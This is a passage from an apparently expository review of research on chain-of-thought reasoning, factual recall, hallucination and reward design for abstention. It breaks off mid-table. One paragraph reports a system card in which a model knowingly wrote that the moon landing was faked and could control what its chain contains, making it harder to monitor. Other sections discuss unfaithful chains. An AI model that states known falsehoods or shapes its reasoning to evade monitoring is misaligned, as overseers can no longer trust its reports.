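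On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then shrank steadily at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

No amount of filler matched the model's own chains over repeated attempts, but filler came close for a single answer. The model's ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same two sets of questions, so filler recovered roughly three quarters of the gain on the first set and a larger share on the second. When a user gets a better answer after a page of reasoning, most of the improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens.

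Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that rows of dots did not help a prompted model. The comparison suggests, but does not show, that reinforcement learning has since taught models to use the extra computation. That would be an unexpected kind of integration, in which the model has learned to think without using the words. But the two experiments also differ in the age and type of the models, and Wei and colleagues tested arithmetic, where each step needs the result of the one before. Settling the question would require giving the same filler to a model before and after it was trained to reason.

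### Feeding the facts back

The words in a chain of thought still help in a way that filler can't. On simple factual questions, the chains of Gemini 2.5 Flash listed possible answers, described searches and recalled related facts, but rarely contained step-by-step logic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. Similarly, thinking of one member of a family can bring another's name to mind.

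To test it, they had a second model extract the facts from each chain. They deleted any fact that repeated the question or revealed either the right answer or the one the original model had chosen. Then they gave the remaining facts back to the original model, as background text in direct mode and in place of the chain in thinking mode. Each version had its own control, in which meaningless text of about the same length replaced the facts.

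Both versions clearly beat their controls. Even with thinking off, a short list of facts recovered most of the gain that thinking brought over repeated attempts. The list did even better with thinking on, and on EntityQuestions it matched the full chain of thought with far fewer tokens.

For example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. In direct mode, it incorrectly named Jitari Malla. Its chain of thought listed all ten kings in order. The researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it named Birendra. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

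Some of the lists still contained the answer in another context, so the model might just have copied it. Deleting every fact that mentioned the answer at all reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than the meaningless text.

The result in direct mode fits the patch view well. The facts worked as ordinary text in a prompt, as Kambhampati's comparison with jogging one's memory would predict, and someone who knew which facts to include could have written them. But the model chose them, for questions it had just failed to answer directly. That resembles the result with prompts for medical codes, where the untrained model needed a person to tell it what to recall first.

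### False statements in the chain

If true facts help a model find the answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 chains for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with no false statements led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

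Much of this gap could come from differences between the questions. A model that knows little about an obscure person will get more facts wrong in the chain and will also get the answer wrong, even if the false facts don't cause the wrong answer. The researchers therefore compared clean and false chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate after false chains against the success rate after clean ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false statements made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

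That evidence is weaker than it may seem. A success rate based on as few as ten chains is imprecise, and imprecision in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line by itself. Some of the remaining difference is probably real, but a slope of 0.84 doesn't mean that a false statement reduces the number of correct answers by 16%. The comparison is also between chains that the model happened to write, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone corrected the false statement.

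Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tried such corrections. They used questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, because these documents settle what is true. They edited each chain at the point where an error began. The edits reversed only 22.5% of the hallucinated outcomes. In the other cases, the reasoning returned to its mistaken path, a pattern they call "chain disloyalty".

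This could mean that the edited words had little effect on the answer. Or the error could have come from the weights or the question, so that the model made it again a few sentences later. Other results in the same work favour the second explanation. When a question contained false information, the models sometimes identified the error during their chain of thought but still invented further "facts" that agreed with the question. They consistently rejected the false information in only 92 of 863 such questions.

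Reflection didn't protect against hallucination either. On error-free questions, hallucinated chains contained about twice as many explicit reflections as chains that led to correct answers (an average of 9.3 versus 4.4), and about twice as many phrases like "but wait". Going back over a claim often made the model more confident in it. Models may also reflect more because they are unsure. Still, signs of careful checking aren't good evidence that an answer is right.

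The link between false statements and wrong answers is useful even if its cause is uncertain. When Gekhman and colleagues kept only chains that stated some facts, expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2%. Keeping only those whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3%. This filtering requires many chains per question and a reliable way to check them, and anyone with a search engine that can verify a chain could usually search for the answer instead. The result is more useful as a hint for training, where developers could reward true statements in the chain.

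### Whether the chain means what it says

Suppressing the chain changes many answers, so the chain clearly affects them, but its sentences may not describe how the model reached them. In the filler experiment, "Let me think." improved the answer about Pennington without explaining how the model found the year.

The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed mostly doubt that chains are reliable accounts of how a model reaches its answer. In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the group trained a model only on correct chains, it still sometimes wrote an invalid chain followed by a correct solution. William Merrill, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, worked on a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain. He sees no guarantee that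 a chain means anything. Weiyan Shi and her colleagues found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some open models' chains had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that the models did nearly as well with half the steps removed.

How much the content of the chain matters probably depends on the task, so these findings conflict less with factual priming than they seem to. In a recall question, the useful parts of the chain are names and facts associated with the answer, and a wrong name can lead to a wrong answer. A formal puzzle already contains everything the model needs, so the model may be able to solve it internally whatever the chain says. The chain's content therefore seems to matter more for hallucinations about the world than for puzzles.

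Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought. One reason to agree with him is that the training formula credits the useless sentences in a successful rollout as much as the useful ones, and the reward does not favour an accurate description of the model's computation over a plausible one. Training can therefore shape every part of a chain and still leave it a poor explanation.

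Sébastien Bubeck disagrees that there is any mystery. When the magazine asked how an OpenAI model had solved a well-known geometry problem, he said the company had released the chain and anyone could read it. But OpenAI had actually released a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another of its models. Readers can use it to check the mathematics, but not to find out which of the model's own words mattered.

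Some chains do show information that the answer leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which instructions pushed the model to contradict its beliefs. For instance, it sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked. In the chain, the model recognised that the claim was false and went along with it because it judged the request to be low in harm. Someone who saw only the answer might attribute the falsehood to ignorance and look for the wrong remedy. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its chain contains, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

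Someone who reads a chain of thought to look for hallucinations needs to check both whether its statements are true and whether the answer follows from them. Checking only the statements isn't enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 58.6% of its SimpleQA-Verified answers wrong when every checkable fact in the chain was true.

### Whether direct answers improve

Under the strongest form of the integration view, training a model with chains of thought also makes its direct answers more accurate. Testing this requires comparing those answers with the direct answers the same model gave before the training.

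There is little evidence of this kind for factual questions. The direct-mode gains that Zhu and colleagues found were in mathematics and came mostly from thinking leakage. Yang and colleagues improved small models' direct recall, but they trained those models without a chain, so the improvement wasn't a by-product of learning to reason.

Comparisons between different models don't point to a large benefit either. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason, recalled slightly fewer facts directly than GPT-4.1, which had no such training, although both had stored about the same share of the facts. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence that the training did harm, but if learning to reason greatly improved direct recall, GPT-5 would probably have recalled more.

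Across three models, Gekhman and colleagues found that stronger models gain less from thinking, and they suggest that more capable models make better use of their knowledge without a chain. But larger models also know more and have fewer wrong answers left to correct. In Wang and colleagues' figures for five Qwen3 models, all of which had learned to reason, the net gain falls from 6.94 points in the smallest to 3.95 in the largest. A small gain from thinking can therefore reflect a model's size as much as reasoning that has become part of its direct answers.

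Abstention is a clearer example of a behavior that didn't carry over from thinking mode to direct mode. GPT-5 mini declines many questions in thinking mode, but in direct mode it attempted 97% of them and got 82% of all the questions wrong. An operator who turned thinking off to save money would lose most of the model's caution.

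## Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning from other training

A reasoning model may make fewer factual errors than its predecessor for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. Its developer may have added training text that states the facts, or trained it to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought. Or the model may only have learned to put its answer where the grading program can read it. To find out what reinforcement learning adds, researchers have to train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the training method.

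Rewarding answer format alone can substantially raise a model's accuracy when its answers are sampled. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used GRPO to train copies of a small pretrained Qwen model on counting puzzles whose answers are whole numbers. One copy was rewarded for finishing within the length limit and stating a final answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy on sampled attempts still rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Copies rewarded only for correct answers reached 70.1% to 77.1%, so more than half of their gain could have come from learning to finish and state an answer. When the model always took the most likely next token instead of sampling, the format reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7%, while the correctness reward raised it to 78.7%.

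### Practising on facts the model couldn't recall

To rule out new facts as the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one set of facts and tested it on another. They started with 5,000 PopQA questions and counted how often each question's subject and answer appear close together in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. The training questions came from pairs that never appear together, and the test questions from pairs that do so more than 100 times. In both sets, they kept only the questions that the model, Qwen3-8B-Instruct, had got wrong on three separate tries. So the model had probably never seen the training facts, and had probably seen the test facts often but couldn't recall them. (Dolma isn't Qwen's own training text, so the counts are only a guide.)

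The two sets also covered different kinds of fact. The 731 training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while most of the 208 test questions were about composers, parents, capitals or birthplaces. Learning who directed a film can't teach a model who someone's father was, so a higher test score would have to come from better use of facts the model had already stored, or from better guessing.

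They then trained copies of the model in six ways. The counts of correct answers in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Method | What the model learns from | New samples | Correct, out of 208 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supplied answers | None | 2 | 0.96% |
| One round of imitating itself | Its own correct answers | Never | 5 | 2.40% |
| Offline GRPO | Its own correct and wrong answers | Never | 7 | 3.37% |
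| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | Its own correct and wrong answers | Once per pass through the questions | 16 | 7.69% |
| Repeated rounds of imitating itself | Its own correct answers | Every batch | 20 | 9.62% |
| Online GRPO | Its own correct and wrong answers | Every batch | 21 | 10.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which tests how much the questions and answers help by themselves, hardly improved the model. In the single round of self-imitation, the model wrote its own answers to the training questions and then learned to imitate the correct ones. This tests whether it learns better from its own wording than from someone else's, and it raised the number of questions answered correctly by three. Offline GRPO also starts from a fixed set of the model's answers, but it makes the wrong ones less likely as well as the correct ones more likely, and it raised the number by two more.

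Replacing the old samples with new ones made a much bigger difference. Under GRPO, the score rose from 7 to 16 when the model wrote new answers on each of its three passes through the questions, and to 21 when it wrote new ones for every batch. Self-imitation's score rose from 5 to 20 with equally fresh samples, although it trained only on correct answers.

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test questions. Repeating the self-imitation clearly helps, adding 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.4 to 11.5). The interval for the difference between online GRPO and repeated self-imitation is −3.9 to +4.8 points, so learning from wrong answers may add nothing, or it may account for nearly half of online GRPO's score.

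The gain was also small in absolute terms. Even the best copy failed on 187 of the 208 questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

The starting score is 0% because of how the researchers chose the questions. A model that gets a question right one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row, and may then succeed on the fourth try without any training. Comparing the methods with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with zero.

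It is less certain what the model learned to do. Qwen3-8B already had a thinking mode, learned by distillation, and responses could run to 10,000 tokens. Training may have brought some of that reasoning into the visible answer, like the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics. The reward also accepted any response that contained the right answer, so naming several candidates improved the chance of earning it. In addition, 25 of the test questions asked for a religion, a sport, an occupation or a country, where a common answer is often right. A model that writes new answers throughout training has more opportunity to learn these habits, so they could explain part of the advantage of fresh samples.

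### Why fresh samples help

A model learns little from a fixed set of samples when the questions are hard, because few of the questions have a correct answer among the samples. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering each training question correctly. If it writes 16 answers per question, it will get at least one right on about 15% of the questions. With a fixed set of samples, it can learn only from those questions. But if early training raises its chance on the other questions to 5%, a new set of 16 answers will include a correct one for 56% of them. Each round makes more questions usable in the next. New samples also contain the model's current mistakes, rather than ones it may have stopped making.

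Yang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained small models to recall facts directly, without a chain of thought. They identified the training questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, about 18% of the total. Training on these alone produced 83% of the improvement from the full set, compared with 31% for an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right. During training on the hard questions, the average reward began near zero and rose steadily, so the model must have found some correct answers that the 128 attempts had missed.

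Yang and colleagues got different results from Zhang and colleagues on repeated self-imitation. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points across three models, compared with 14.4 for GRPO. When Llama was trained with self-imitation, its accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They conclude that a model also needs to learn from its wrong answers.

The two teams refreshed the samples at different rates, which may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues repeated the self-imitation for at most 15 rounds, each covering the whole training set, while their GRPO models generated new answers at every step. On the counting puzzles, Chaudhry used three rounds of self-imitation, while GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. The three rounds closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead over a single round. Self-imitation came close to GRPO only in the experiment that refreshed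 both equally often. The tasks and models also differed, so the Natural Questions experiment is worth rerunning with new samples for every batch.

Zhang and colleagues and Chaudhry both found that one round of self-imitation captures little of the benefit of reinforcement learning. To give self-imitation a fair chance, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for it on each set of puzzles and only one for GRPO. Their results count against the idea that reinforcement learning only selects good training examples.

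### Training on trivia with a chain of thought

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, with the model writing a chain of thought before each answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 40,000 of its own chains that had led to correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using two measures for TriviaQA. HotpotQA questions require more than one fact.

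| Test | Before | After imitating correct chains | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, recall | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.5 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions, recall | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA, recall | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA, recall | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Imitation gave a little over a third of the improvement in TriviaQA recall. Imitation was a single round with no fresh samples, so the rest of the improvement could have come from fresh samples, learning from wrong answers, or more practice. The reinforcement learning used about 317,000 samples over 1,240 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question.

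Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the model on correct answers alone, with a stock phrase in place of the chain of thought. Its recall of other answers fell to about 26%, compared with 45.2% for the original model with an empty thinking block.

The two measures for TriviaQA show how much of an improvement can come from wording. Exact match requires the answer to be the same as the reference, apart from details such as punctuation. For recall, another model extracts the answer and a program checks whether it contains the reference. The training gave full reward for an exact match and half for a longer answer that contained the right one. Exact match rose by 27 points and recall by 10. Exact match alone would overstate how much the model's memory improved, because it also rises when answers become tidier.

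Even a more flexible grader can overstate the gain from training. Yang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The people accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a gain of 8 points. The language model accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14 points. Its gain was larger because it wrongly rejected fewer correct answers after training. The samples are small, and Yang and colleagues treat the closer agreement after training as a sign that their models weren't exploiting the grader. It also suggests that the models' answers had become easier to grade.

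The improvement carried over only weakly to the harder questions in SimpleQA. Recall rose by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and imitation had achieved almost as large a gain. Practice on easier trivia seems to help little with questions the model rarely answers correctly.

It is hard to tell from the chains why the trained model did better. Its chains on TriviaQA averaged 107 tokens, up from 94 before training, but the copy trained to imitate correct chains averaged 104 and improved much less. When asked who wrote the stories in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's whole chain was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." But when asked which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in, the trained model named Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico. Ma and Hewitt suggest that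 better reasoning and better judgement about when to stop may not be separate, since a short chain may mean the model has detected that it needs no more reasoning.

Alternatively, training may have improved the model's recall directly, with the chain contributing little. The three models that Yang and colleagues trained without a chain gained 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA, similar to GPT-OSS-20B's 10. So reinforcement learning could explain the improvement without reasoning. Running the trained GPT-OSS-20B with an empty thinking block would show how much of its gain depends on the chain.

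### What changes inside the model

If training improves a model's access to facts without changing the stored facts, signs of this should appear in the model's internal states. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in Qwen2.5-32B and three models derived from it. They took 100 medical codes and wrote a question and a statement about each, such as "What does code 87.15 mean?" and "Code 87.15 means contrast radiogram of the sinus." They ran each model on both and recorded its internal state at the last token in each of its 64 layers.

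They compared these numbers with the pretrained model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Similarity to pretrained model, questions | Similarity to pretrained model, statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled from R1 | 0.808 | 0.892 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that later training changes how a model processes a question but leaves its stored facts intact. The direction of the difference fits that conclusion, but the difference is tiny for the reasoning model. Both kinds of text stayed very close to the original, and the gap between them is 0.011. The instruct model has almost the same gap, so the gap can't be specific to learning to reason. A simpler explanation is that all these models have learned to respond when a question ends, which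 could change their state at the end of any question, whether or not they know the answer.

The comparison used published models, not the copies from the controlled experiment. Repeating it on those copies would show whether online GRPO does more than supervised fine-tuning to change how a model processes questions.

A behavioural test gives some support to the idea that reasoning models are better at searching their memory. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes and asked for the closest category that contains both. They scored the path each model recalled through the classification, where 1 is perfect. When each code was one step below the category, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 did better when the steps from both codes totalled four or more, and it led by 0.107 at six steps. Each depth had only 20 questions, and the two models differ in more than reinforcement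 learning. But the pattern would explain why training can help with medical codes and do much less for a birthday, which has no path leading to it.

### Reasoning models that recall less

Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve recall. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares published reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions. It groups the models by whether developers used fine-tuning on chains of thought, reinforcement learning, or both. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for nine of the twelve models.

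| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8% → 79.0% | 23.8% → 28.5% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Its own direct mode | 61.1% → 65.1% | 5.8% → 6.7% |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Pretrained model | 68.1% → 70.8% | 8.4% → 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Pretrained model | 45.4% → 15.5% | 4.9% → 1.8% |
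| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | Pretrained model | 54.5% → 34.4% | 5.3% → 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Pretrained model | 64.1% → 58.5% | 9.7% → 5.9% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Pretrained model | 63.2% → 47.2% | 7.2% → 3.9% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Pretrained model | 64.1% → 63.0% | 9.7% → 7.4% |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B, thinking mode | Pretrained model | 60.6% → 62.3% | 7.8% → 5.2% |

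All four models with both stages improved on both tests. Every model with only one stage got worse on at least one test, and its average score across the two tests fell. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and either stage alone increases it.

However, the comparisons aren't equally strict. Three of the four models with both stages were compared with an instruct model or a direct mode, while the models with one stage were compared with a pretrained model. Qwen3-14B counts as worse because its SimpleQA score is below the pretrained model's, while Qwen3-32B counts as better because it beats its own direct mode. Compared with its own direct mode, Qwen3-14B would also count as better on TriviaQA, where Wang and colleagues found that thinking raised its score from 59.1% to 62.8%.

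The fall in accuracy from 45.4% to 15.5% is too large for differences in baselines to explain, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many false statements MiMo-7B-RL-Zero made.

### Lost facts or failed answers

Yao and colleagues describe two ways these models go wrong. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rephrasing the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. When asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated versions of an invented speech about fear and never gave an answer. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the chain's conclusion. When asked who founded the jazz group Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model reached the expected answer, Freddie Keppard, in its chain but then answered Fred Hager.

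A language model checked how often these faults appeared among wrong answers on TriviaQA. Of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, 14.7% showed flaw repetition and 4.3% a mismatch, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. These faults can't explain all of DeepMath-Zero's decline. It failed to answer 65.6% of the questions correctly, so the two faults together affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if it would have answered all of those correctly without the faults, more than a third of its 20-point fall would remain unexplained.

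DeepMath-Zero probably still stores most of the facts it has stopped retrieving or stating. Yao and colleagues measured how much training had changed the weights of four models, and DeepMath-Zero's had changed the least. GLM-4-Z1-32B's had changed nearly 300 times as much on average, yet its recall improved. This evidence is not conclusive, because small changes to weights can have large effects.

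Format failure is one likely reason. A pretrained model that is then trained only by reinforcement learning learns to answer in the template used in that training, usually on problems with short, checkable answers. A trivia question preceded by three worked examples looks quite different. Endless repetition also fits this explanation, because fine-tuning on complete examples teaches a model when to stop, and this model skipped that step. If format were the whole problem, a little fine-tuning on well-formed answers to unrelated questions should restore most of the lost score.

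The subject of the training may matter as much as whether fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning. Developers trained models like DeepMath-Zero mainly on mathematics and other formal problems, which don't reward recalling facts about the world. Recall improved when Ma and Hewitt, and also Yang and colleagues, used factual questions instead. Models with both stages were also trained more broadly. The last stages for R1 and the largest Qwen3 models, for example, went well beyond mathematics. The better results of models with both stages may therefore come from the variety of rewards, not from that order.

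The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the models trained on factual questions had already learned to follow instructions. The missing experiment would train a pretrained model on factual questions using only reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for differences in training data and settings. The survey by Hu and colleagues also contrasts Yao and colleagues' conclusion with Li and Ng's (2025) finding that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

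Yao and colleagues offer a further explanation, that training a model in a single stage destroys its internal information about when it is likely to be wrong. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct, and reported that it did much worse on models trained this way. But the reported accuracies can't support the claim, because nine of the ten are identical to the models' own scores on TriviaQA. The classifier's reported accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, while a classifier that always predicted that the model's answer was wrong would be right about 84.5% of the time.

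Their measure of consistency is more useful. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap between the two rates grew from 11.4 to 15.6 points for DeepMath-Zero and shrank from 14.6 to 12.0 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. So repeating a question to see whether the answer changes would be a less reliable check on DeepMath-Zero than on the model it came from.

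### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Distilled models often write chains that look like R1's, but they don't recall facts as well as one might expect. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on medical codes. With the direct prompt, the version distilled from R1 scored 37.5%, about the same as the instruct model's 37.9%, while the reasoning model scored 48.2%. The pretrained model scored 22.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of its deficit must come from failing to answer in the required form. With the structured prompt, the gap between the distilled and reasoning models shrank from 10.7 points to 5.8.

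On PopQA, the distilled model scored 32.8%, slightly above the instruct model with the structured prompt (31.0%), and the reasoning model again scored highest, at 37.5%. So distillation doesn't always harm recall, but in these tests it helped less than the reasoning model's training did.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model wrote phrases like "Wait" but never gave up its first idea. In one, it decided that code 00.09 meant a kind of therapeutic ultrasound, paused to double-check, repeated the claim and used it to reject the other options. In the remaining 20%, the model switched among several options and chose a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had copied the language of self-correction without learning to correct itself. This is plausible, but a sample of wrong answers will naturally contain failed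 corrections. A fair test would count the same phrases in wrong answers from the reasoning model, and in right answers from both models.

The way each method trains the model gives another reason to expect the difference. A teacher's chain may state facts that the student doesn't store, and distillation makes the student more likely to write such statements anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model has to reach the answer with its own knowledge, and training makes chains that fail less likely. Training on its own chains isn't enough, since a single round of self-imitation barely helped Qwen3-8B. The model also has to keep generating new chains as it improves, which it doesn't do when it trains on a fixed set from a teacher.

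## How the training reward raises or lowers hallucination

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns the reward. If only correct answers are rewarded, a model can learn to reason well by default while also learning to make things up, because it is sometimes rewarded for a guess but never for saying "I don't know". This may be one reason o3 gave more wrong answers than o1.

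### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is 30% sure of a birthday. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing beats abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Their argument is about tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that developers optimise their models for such benchmarks. The same arithmetic applies to a training reward, which acts on the weights directly.

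A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better to abstain. Guessing now pays only above 50% confidence. To move that threshold to another confidence $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

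which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but by their own formula 2 belongs to a threshold of 67%.) They propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a single model can learn to be bold at 50% and cautious at 90%.

In GRPO, the reward's effect on abstentions depends on the other rollouts for the same question. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, four are wrong and three abstain.

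| Rollout | Number | Advantage if rewards are 1 and 0 | Advantage if rewards are +1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Abstained | 3 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, a single lucky guess makes all three abstentions less likely, because they receive the same 0 as wrong answers. With the penalty, the abstentions become more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, because the average reward is then below zero.

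### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a correctness reward affects how often a model declines to answer. They trained four small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems, then tested them on three sets of questions without answers. One set had 600 word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, and another had 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

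Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or none after training. Refusals fell for every model on every set. The instruction in the prompt didn't prevent this, so the training had changed the models' own tendency to answer. This counts against the patch view, under which such tendencies stay as they were, but it isn't the improvement expected under the integration view.

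Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The edited version leaves out "starting with 1". After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the mixed set, it wrote that the problem gave neither the first number nor how many there were, and declined to answer.

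With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the factual questions, compared with 8% and 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model, which specialises in mathematics, barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

The 99% is hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematics. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. Training may also have rewarded the model for declining some problems that had answers, because OpenAI's o3-mini edited the training problems and about 13% of its edits failed a manual check.

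*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in published models. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning models train most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Published models differ in more than their rewards, so Shi and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence about the cause.

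These models may be able to tell when a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This would help explain why the two instruct models in Shi and colleagues' mixed training learned to decline so quickly, often reaching their highest refusal rates within 50 steps.

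### A separate score for "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to put the penalty into the training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two instruct models with GRPO using two rewards. The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which GRPO's subtraction and division make equivalent to 1 and 0. The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets.

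The table shows averages over the four tests when the models answered from memory. The abstentions and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
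| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The two-way reward raised accuracy by about five points but increased wrong answers by nine or ten points, because the models stopped abstaining. The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and Qwen's by almost four fifths. Training on the same questions with the same algorithm raised or lowered hallucination depending on how the reward scored "I don't know".

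This work does include a prompting-only baseline, and training with the three-way reward clearly beat it. But the baseline uses only one prompt per model, so the results don't show how much a better prompt could achieve. Sampling several answers from the untrained Llama model and taking the most common one also reduced hallucination and increased abstention, so the model already had part of the ability before this training.

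Changing the reward for abstaining should shift the confidence at which a model starts to answer. If a correct answer gets a reward of $1$, a wrong answer $-1$ and an abstention $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when $p - (1-p) > a$, or $p > (1+a)/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested three values of $a$ on CRAG, letting the Llama model read retrieved documents.

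| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
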